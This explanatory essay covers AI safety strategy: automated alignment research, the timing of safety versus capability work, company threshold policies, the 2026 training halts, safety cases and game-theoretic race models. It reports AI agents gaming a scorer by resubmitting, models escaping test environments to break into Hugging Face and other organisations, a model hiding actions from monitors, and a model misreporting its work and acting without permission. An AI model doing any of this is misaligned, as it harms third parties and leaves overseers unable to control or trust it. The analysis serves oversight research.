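For each fault, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The agents shared their results and tried again. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on test data. The evaluator disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

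The evaluator measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. If a model resists 60% of attacks before training and 80% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap. The agents' overall score combined three to five safety benchmarks and was zero if any one of them showed no improvement. For all ten faults, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvement carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.

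Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas, which covered seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The humans submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it after seeing how it did, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. When scores are noisy, the best of 150 is usually partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers at leading companies might have done better. They conclude that AI can find promising methods on a scale that people can't match, with people choosing what to measure and refining what the agents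 find. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips used to train the models. Eight hours of one human researcher's time cost $1,200.

The capability-first plan depends on each generation of AI helping to align a stronger one, and a further experiment comes closer to testing this. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The model trained on that data scored 65% on an automated audit of the same ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The model trained on Sonnet 5's data might do less well on faults that nobody measured.

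All ten faults already had benchmarks, so the agents could measure their progress. They would have no such measure for a fault that nobody has noticed. Other faults may appear only after an AI system has worked on something for days, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

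Bowkis and colleagues argue that deciding whether the next system is safe is much harder than anything in that experiment. Human judgement about safety is systematically unreliable, and agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. They may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

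Individually sound studies can together lead to a false conclusion. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If copies of the same AI model ran all five and share one blind spot, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10. Someone who assumes independence could then underestimate the risk by a factor of 10,000. This can happen even if no AI system intends to deceive anyone.

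Owen Cotton-Barratt argues in *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024) that the benefit of automating research may depend on whether AI speeds up safety or capability work first. Speeding up safety research first would lower the safety tax, the extra time and money needed to build AI safely, before the most dangerous systems arrive. If capability research speeds up first, developers reach those systems while the tax is still high.

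Suppose a dangerous capability and the safeguard against it each need 24 months of work at today's speed, and AI eventually triples the speed of both. If AI starts helping safety research after 6 months and capability research after 12, the safeguard is ready in month 12 and the capability arrives in month 16. If the starting dates are swapped, the total amount of help is the same, but the capability arrives in month 12 and the safeguard is ready four months too late.

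The evidence suggests that AI will take over capability research sooner than the hardest safety research, because it is easier to tell whether a model has become more capable than whether it can be trusted. Well-defined safety problems, like the ten in the August study, may not lag at all. Governments and companies can also influence the order. Gan describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project that would let AI researchers use only models that are nine months old. If that limit applied only to capability research, safety researchers could use the newest models and would get their help first.

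### Time at each level of capability

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond to the claim that stronger AI will produce safety progress by arguing that racing leaves less time to use each generation of AI for safety research. If racing doubles the pace of development, each generation has only half as long to help before the next one replaces it. Safety researchers get better tools sooner, but they reach every level of capability having done less work with the earlier tools.

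For example, suppose each generation is the best available for 12 months, and a safety team completes one useful project a month with its help. After four generations, the team has finished 48 projects. If each generation lasts only 6 months, it has finished 24. If making a dangerous fifth generation safe takes 30 of those projects, the team will be ready in time only on the slower schedule.

This holds only if everything else stays the same, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say. If the safety team doubles in size as the pace doubles, and its projects can run side by side, it still completes 48 projects. The two authors think the opposite is more likely, because competition pulls people and AI systems into capability work.

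The argument also weakens if researchers learn most of what they can from a model soon after it appears, as Bostrom expects of the first AGI. If each generation yields ten useful results in its first three months and one more every three months after that, it yields 13 in a year and 11 in six months. Four generations then yield 52 results at the slower pace and 44 at the faster one, so doubling the pace reduces the total by about 15% instead of half.

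Holding capability back can fail altogether when the AI systems already in use are dangerous. In Gan's model, slowing down adds to the state risk of living with those systems and does not by itself reduce the step risk of moving to the next ones. Extra time lowers overall risk only if safety research reduces the danger by more than the longer exposure adds.

Suppose today's systems carry a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each month, and moving to the next generation carries a 10% chance if nobody does any more research. The table shows the total risk for six months and for a year at the current level.

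| Time safety research needs to halve the risk of the next step | Total risk, 12 months at this level | Total risk, 6 months at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| 24 months | 9.3% | 9.5% |
| 60 months | 10.9% | 10.4% |

When research reduces risk quickly, the slower schedule is clearly safer. When research needs five years to halve the risk, the faster schedule is slightly better, because the slower schedule's extra months mostly add exposure to the risk. Gan's scenario is far more optimistic than any of these rows, since it assumes that a lab could halve the danger from all its later models in 2.9 months by putting all its computing power into safety research. Even so, its strongest model starts out about 57 times as dangerous as the proposed limit of roughly 1% a month allows. Getting below the limit takes 5.8 halvings, or at least 17.2 months of such research.

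### What waiting costs the living

Delay also has drawbacks unrelated to AI risk. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that a safe superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. His paper counts only the interests of people already alive.

He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. With superintelligence, he assumes, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it today carries a probability x of killing everybody, launching raises average life expectancy as long as

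(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. This compares launching now with never launching. It doesn't show that anyone should accept such a risk when waiting could reduce it, and Bostrom goes on to ask how long the wait should be.

In his basic timing model, the risk starts at p₀ and safety work shrinks it at a rate r. People die at a rate m₀ (1/40 a year) before the launch and m₁ (1/1,400 a year) after a successful one. The best delay is

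t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or no delay at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | Best delay | Risk remaining at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The best delay is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate rate. If the work is very fast, it is soon finished, and if it is very slow, more people die waiting than the extra safety saves. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually short unless the initial risk is very high. Waiting stops being worthwhile once another year of research would save fewer expected years of life than ordinary deaths would take in that year. That can happen while the remaining risk is still alarming, as in the second row, where it is 19%.

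The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the acceptable risk in the simple comparison would fall from 97% to 33%. Waiting longer also makes sense for people who are cautious about gambling with their lives, and for everyone if medicine improves without superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that waiting 50 years might be reasonable if we became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years.

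Counting future generations could change the answer even more. Extinction would prevent all the lives that might have followed, while a delay of a few decades would prevent only a small fraction of them. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on this view, reducing existential risk can in theory justify very long delays. He had planned to analyse this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* too, but says in a forum version that he left it for later because the text was already so long.

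Averages also hide who gains and who loses. Bostrom notes that the risk in his formula could stand for the share of humanity that dies. If so, the simple comparison would favour a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people, as long as the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Few people would accept that, which suggests that life expectancy alone is the wrong test. His later models give less weight to each additional year of a very long life, and he says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. His criticism fits the paper's advice to hurry towards AGI better than its advice to pause before deploying it.

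### When faster growth lowers risk

Concern for future generations doesn't always favour delay, however. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask how the speed of technological progress affects the chance that civilisation ever destroys itself. They start with a world in which the danger at any moment depends only on its level of technology, A. If δ(A) is the danger per year at that level and v(A) is the speed at which the world passes through it, then

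total risk = ∫ δ(A) / v(A) dA

and the chance of surviving is e^(−total risk). Doubling the speed everywhere halves the total. A danger of 1% a year, which reaches 26% over thirty years, reaches only 14% if the world gets through the dangerous stretch in fifteen. Stopping partway is the worst choice, because any constant danger eventually leads to a catastrophe if it lasts for ever.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner thus see the same shortening of each stage as an advantage because it reduces total exposure to danger, whereas Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum focus on how much researchers learn. Who is right about AI depends on whether most of the danger comes from living with existing systems or from building the next one unprepared.

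In the simple version of the model, speeding up helps only if advanced technology eventually becomes very safe. Otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect safety. As people grow richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a sensible government gives up more consumption for protection. Risk then rises with early growth and falls with later growth, as some kinds of pollution do. The newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high, though growing faster than that would add risk.

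The result can reverse if governments buy far less protection than people can afford, or if speed itself creates danger. When each new invention carries a fixed, one-off risk, going faster under the same policy doesn't change the total risk, while stopping permanently would avoid the risks that remain. Much of the concern about superintelligence is about this kind of one-off risk.

Their central result also assumes that all technologies speed up together. In one example, the danger at time t is Aₜ × xₜ, where A is risky technology and x measures how much danger remains after protective policies and tools. Protection improves steadily, so x falls as 1/(1 + t)², while A grows as (1 + t)ᵏ. If the risky technology is held still, with k at zero, the chance of surviving for ever is about 37%. With k at one half, it is about 14%. With k at 1.5, the danger still falls every year, but so slowly that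 the total over all time is infinite and the chance of surviving is zero. A race that speeds up AI capability while laws and safety research continue at their old pace resembles this last case more than the balanced growth in their central result.

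## How to advance capability only as safeguards are shown to work

A developer doesn't have to choose between stopping and pressing ahead in the hope that stronger AI will solve the safety problems. It can keep advancing capability but make each dangerous step wait until tests show that the safeguards for it work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three companies' written policies of this kind and finds much the same procedure in each:

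1. The company names a capability that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems.
2. It sets a threshold for that capability.
3. It tests its models during training, before deployment and afterwards, trying to draw out everything they can do.
4. It puts safeguards in place before a model above the threshold goes any further.
5. If the safeguards aren't good enough, it halts deployment or development.

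This rule causes delay only if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready. If the model reaches it in month 10, there is no delay when the safeguards were ready in month 8, and the delay is five months when they take until month 15. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can accept the same rule, because it causes little delay if safety turns out to be easy. They still have to agree on where the threshold lies and what counts as a working safeguard.

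### OpenAI's cyber threshold, step by step

OpenAI first published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how OpenAI chooses which capabilities to track. Each must pose a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to undo. Three areas qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

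OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds in each area. A model at "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a model at "Critical" could open new ones. Both need adequate safeguards before release, but only a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws unaided or, when given only a general goal, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target.

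In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and, as a precaution, treated it as High for cybersecurity, its first model at that level. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards with each later release. Its later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, remained at High.

Astra came next, and OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that after a few days of tests it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Because of that uncertainty, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use in which Astra acted as an agent. If it had waited for a firm answer, more than three weeks of development would have gone ahead under the old controls.

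OpenAI spent those weeks gathering evidence, which it describes in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known flaws. Some of those flaws might have appeared in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra also did much better than Sol on this test, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke through the defences of a well-protected web browser and a well-protected operating system. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, about seven months after its first High model.

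The framework then required safeguards against two dangers. One was that criminals would use Astra. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with a cyberattack, Astra refused 91.5% of them and Sol refused 59%. Other filters back up the model's own refusals. The second danger was that Astra would attack something on its own initiative. OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

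OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and began releasing Astra that month. It initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

Because of the rule, a test result led to restrictions on a model while OpenAI was still developing it. But OpenAI wrote the threshold and decided whether its own safeguards were good enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can approve or reject under the oversight of a board committee. "Sufficiently minimize" has no number attached, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether a refusal rate of 80% would have kept Astra off the market.

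### The promise to halt

The fifth step, halting, is the most expensive one, and Anthropic's policy shows how hard it is to keep a promise to do it.

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required specific safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind.

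The policy also addressed the risk that a model might cross a threshold between tests. Anthropic would test again each time the effective computing power behind a model (a measure that also counts better methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It would set the tests to raise the alarm early, with a sixfold safety margin. If a capability becomes dangerous at 600 units of computing power, for example, the alarm is set at 100. A model that passes at 90 units is next tested at 360, where it sets off the alarm before reaching 600. This method works only if computing power is a good guide to danger.

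Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the pledge with a promise to publish roadmaps for Anthropic's safety work and regular reports on risk. Anthropic would now pause over inadequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's main reason was that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It also argued that tests often can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, which makes the threshold a poor trigger for something as drastic as a halt.

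Critics thought the change removed the most important part. The newsletter *Transformer* headlined its account "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR told *Time* he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The exception for close competition is also very wide. Dario Amodei wrote in November that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition for pausing would seldom apply.

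Yet Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei reported the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the sequel to his September essay. He wrote that it would last at least six weeks and that no incident had prompted it, in a passage quoted in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and better protection against theft than it could then provide.

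The company also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others were to follow, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This is stronger evidence of changed priorities than the delay alone, because staff who move to safety work are no longer preparing the next advance in capability while training waits.

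Anthropic gave up its pledge, then did something close to what it had pledged. Written pledges still matter, because they let employees, rivals and governments know in advance what will cause a halt and object if the halt doesn't come. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) reports that Anthropic presents its recent measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic could therefore end them at any time without breaking its word.

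The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has a more basic objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which its good practices spread because rivals have to match them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz accepts that this sometimes works, but argues that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have that influence, which pushes others to develop superintelligence faster. He also considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Amodei as calling a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

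### The halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work several times in 2026, so we can examine what triggers a halt in practice and how long it lasts.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also got into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It first stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then examined each type of work before letting it restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, often using real software tools, and gets a reward for succeeding.

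The pause gave OpenAI time to isolate its training systems better and extend its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. When it had to move work to more secure systems, it moved safety and alignment research first, so safety researchers got the newest models back before some of their colleagues did. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models does.

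OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

Three weeks later, OpenAI had to stop again. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that it lasted 11 days.

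During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which the company admits that some of them succeeded. They found previously unknown software flaws, got out of their isolated environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. It also reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a fairly limited reassurance, since a capable agent might exploit a harder route.

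Some independent evidence also comes from a pilot earlier in the year, in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems. They found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

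OpenAI made a separate decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more inclined to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe. Mowshowitz, who quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the decision but notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed it to the normal course of business. Altman's explanation is reasonable, since a model that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. The decision therefore tells us little about what OpenAI would do with a model that was popular with customers but worried safety researchers.

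Anthropic had its own incidents. At the end of July, it disclosed that a review of 141,000 test runs had found that Claude broke into three organisations. A month later, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments.

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
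|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face incident; signs that Astra might be Critical | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Stronger isolation, monitoring and evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic, August | Followed the discovery that Claude had broken into three organisations | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Improvements to alignment and security |
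| OpenAI, September | A model in training gained limited internet access | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days | Repairs to the flaws found; no live internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Internal tests found more deception and unauthorised action | Public release | Cancelled | None for this version; OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; a higher standard for the next generation | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Better alignment and protection against theft |

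These halts show that companies can stop expensive work at short notice. They are weaker evidence for threshold rules, because most began after something had gone wrong. Of the five, only OpenAI's August halt involved a written capability threshold, and even then the incident came first.

They were also short. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", and it would use up half of a company's three-month lead. But six weeks is only about 8% of the 17.2 months of full-time safety research that the strongest model in Gan's scenario would need. The comparison is a little unfair, because security flaws are often quick to repair once found. Finding out whether a model can be trusted takes longer, and 11 days is very little time to do that.

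### Safety cases before training continues

Most industries that use safety cases write them before a product goes into service. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, likewise tie safety cases to deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

OpenAI took up that idea eight days after its September incident. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It chose this stage because a model can already do harm during training. A model that learns to cheat to earn rewards, and has access to tools, may break into somebody else's computers long before anyone decides whether to release it.

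The full argument would have to show that a particular run is unlikely to cause serious harm. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines ask for evidence on three subjects:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should clean up their training tasks so that cheating doesn't earn rewards, and penalise models that try it. They should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this blocks the run. The automated graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, because a model that earns rewards for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions.
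- **Containment.** Developers should isolate the model and repeatedly have partly trained versions attack that isolation to find the gaps.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should detect misaligned actions and alert somebody on call. Developers should store records of what each agent did in a form that nobody can alter.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines also have several senior managers review the run, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto it. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

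Giving each manager a veto makes approval harder to get, because one doubtful manager can stop a training run. This reverses the unilateralist's curse, in which one overconfident person can start something dangerous. The veto helps less if the managers share a blind spot or a financial incentive to approve, which is a risk because they all work for the company that wants to train the model.

The hardest part is producing evidence that the safeguards work. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be difficult to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. An engineer can test a wing until it breaks and use the result for the next hundred wings, but a developer has to show that a model is safe while training is still changing it. A safety case might also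 rely on monitoring to catch whatever containment misses, and the flaw that METR and Redwood found would have undermined that monitoring.

By November, OpenAI reported that safety cases were in use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages: research, use by its own employees, and release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. In the first stage, when nobody knows whether a model is well aligned, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, and it no longer gives frontier models live internet access during training. It has to rely more on alignment later, when the model gets access to company systems or customers' computers.

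OpenAI can also stop a model faster. The system it described in November can halt further output from research models within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, but giving that instruction may take much longer. Under the August procedure, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. Staff then had up to 30 more minutes to establish that it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work, so an agent could keep working for an hour, which is long enough to do a lot.

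### How threshold rules fail

A company can change the rule. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is the clearest case, but OpenAI has also narrowed its framework. Its April 2025 revision moved the risk of AI persuasion out of the framework and into OpenAI's other policies. It also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI first confirms that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledges the adjustment.

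Some revisions make the rules stricter, such as OpenAI's plan, announced in August, to extend its framework to cover more of training. Readers can tell stricter revisions from looser ones by comparing the old and new versions line by line and checking what the company's next model can do. A revision deserves suspicion if it comes shortly before one of the company's own models would have broken the old rule. It is harder to notice when a company keeps a threshold but starts accepting weaker safeguards at that level. Readers can see this only if the company publishes the results it relied on, such as Astra's refusal rate, for each new model.

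Tests can also miss what they are meant to find. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes giving some of its employees a model that could work on a problem for a long time. The model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests hadn't caught, partly because its persistence gave it more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, added monitoring that follows a task from start to finish, and then restored limited access.

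OpenAI treats this as a success for gradual deployment, and in a way it was, since a small group found the problem before the public could. But the model had already passed its tests when it was found unsafe. Other signs of weak tests are a perfect score, like Astra's 100%, and outside testers getting more capability out of a model than its developer did.

A poor choice of measure could build this weakness into the rules for a whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports on a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that every company should prove its safeguards before its models cross shared capability thresholds. They would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, combined with other tests. If the model gives the correct next piece a probability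 pᵢ at each of N points, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the right answer a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it improves fairly smoothly and, unlike an exam score, has no obvious limit. But a model taught to reason for an hour before answering may solve much harder problems while its perplexity stays the same, so it could gain a dangerous ability without crossing any threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges this problem and the difficulty of comparing figures from different laboratories. For the first threshold, OpenAI suggests that the safeguards companies have to prove should focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

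The most serious failures of 2026 happened inside the companies, before release. Astra, the first model at the Critical level, played no part in the Hugging Face incident, so the models that did were below the level at which the framework required safeguards during development. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, but the models in its test environment ran without them.

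Several of its other rules have the same gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, covers released models but covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get round human oversight. The September guidelines for safety cases apply to reinforcement learning but not to internal or external deployment. The November policy covers more, with monitoring for all internal use that involves tools.

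People outside a company can't see most internal failures, so it matters who notices them first. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI has since reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. A company's safeguards have at least partly worked if its monitors catch an agent in the act, but they have failed if the victim finds out first, as Hugging Face did, whatever level the company had assigned to the model.

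## When rivals will slow down together

Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt because it didn't want to stop alone while less careful developers carried on. A joint halt would avoid that problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and examines what makes coordination so hard.

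They and others use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It can show what would have to be true for Hassabis and Amodei each to slow down out of self-interest, though it can't predict what either will do. Game theorists look for stable outcomes, in which nobody would do better by changing only their own choice. These outcomes, called Nash equilibria, can still be terrible for everyone.

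### A race with one finish line

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

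A team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.9 scores 0.6. It loses to a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.8 and launches an AI with a 60% chance of disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but as e rises to 1, a rival's success becomes as bad as a disaster.

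How much danger follows depends on what the teams know. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% | 8% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% | 23% |

The danger falls as μ rises, because a team gains at most one point by giving up all its safety, and one point matters less when capabilities are further apart. Surprisingly, the danger rises or stays the same as the teams learn more.

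A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning. If μ = 2, cutting its safety by 0.1 raises that chance by 0.05. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds 0.1 to the chance of disaster, an average loss of 0.05. If the team starts from full safety, the gain and the loss cancel out, so it has no reason to cut.

Now suppose both teams know that one leads by 0.25. The team behind gets nothing if the leader wins, so it will take any chance of success. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the team behind could win by choosing a level just below 0.35. The leader can rule this out only by cutting its own safety to 0.25, because the team behind would then need a level below zero to win. The leader therefore wins with an AI that has a 75% chance of causing a disaster. A leader ahead by one point or more could choose complete safety and still win.

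Armstrong and colleagues describe a "curse of too much information", in which a race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capability as well as their own. If teams know only their own, the weak ones take the big risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. Once they know both, the race is dangerous whenever the teams are close in capability, which happens more often than both being weak.

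Full information isn't always more dangerous than private information. Halving enmity to 0.5 cuts the risk under full information from 42% to 23% at μ = 2. With enmity at 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 42% under full information and 56% under private information.

### Luck, waiting and rewards

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If k is a country's capability minus its safety, its chance of beating a rival is

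P(country 1 wins) = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of half a point wins 62% of the time when m is 1 and 95% of the time when m is 6. In the case they plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is the more dangerous arrangement only when m is above about 6. Below that, cutting corners gains too little even in a close race, and countries that can see they are far apart compete less.

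Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States couldn't check, believed it was far behind, and built as fast as it could. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Secrecy sped up the race in this case, but public information can do the same. The launch of Sputnik showed everyone that the contest was close, and the United States sped up in response. Both cases were picked to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence that it is right.

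In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model countries that can wait until they understand a technology better. A country that is behind usually holds back until it catches up if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. If it is very hostile and nearly as capable as the leader, it gambles while it is behind, and the shared danger falls once it draws level. They also find that making a risky technology safer can partly or wholly backfire when countries have so far refrained from using it, because they become more tempted to use it.

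Using a related model, Stafford and Trager find in *The IAEA Solution* (2022) that the leading country can sometimes get the country behind to give up one kind of technology by sharing other discoveries in return. The bargain needs no outside enforcer as long as both countries gain from keeping it.

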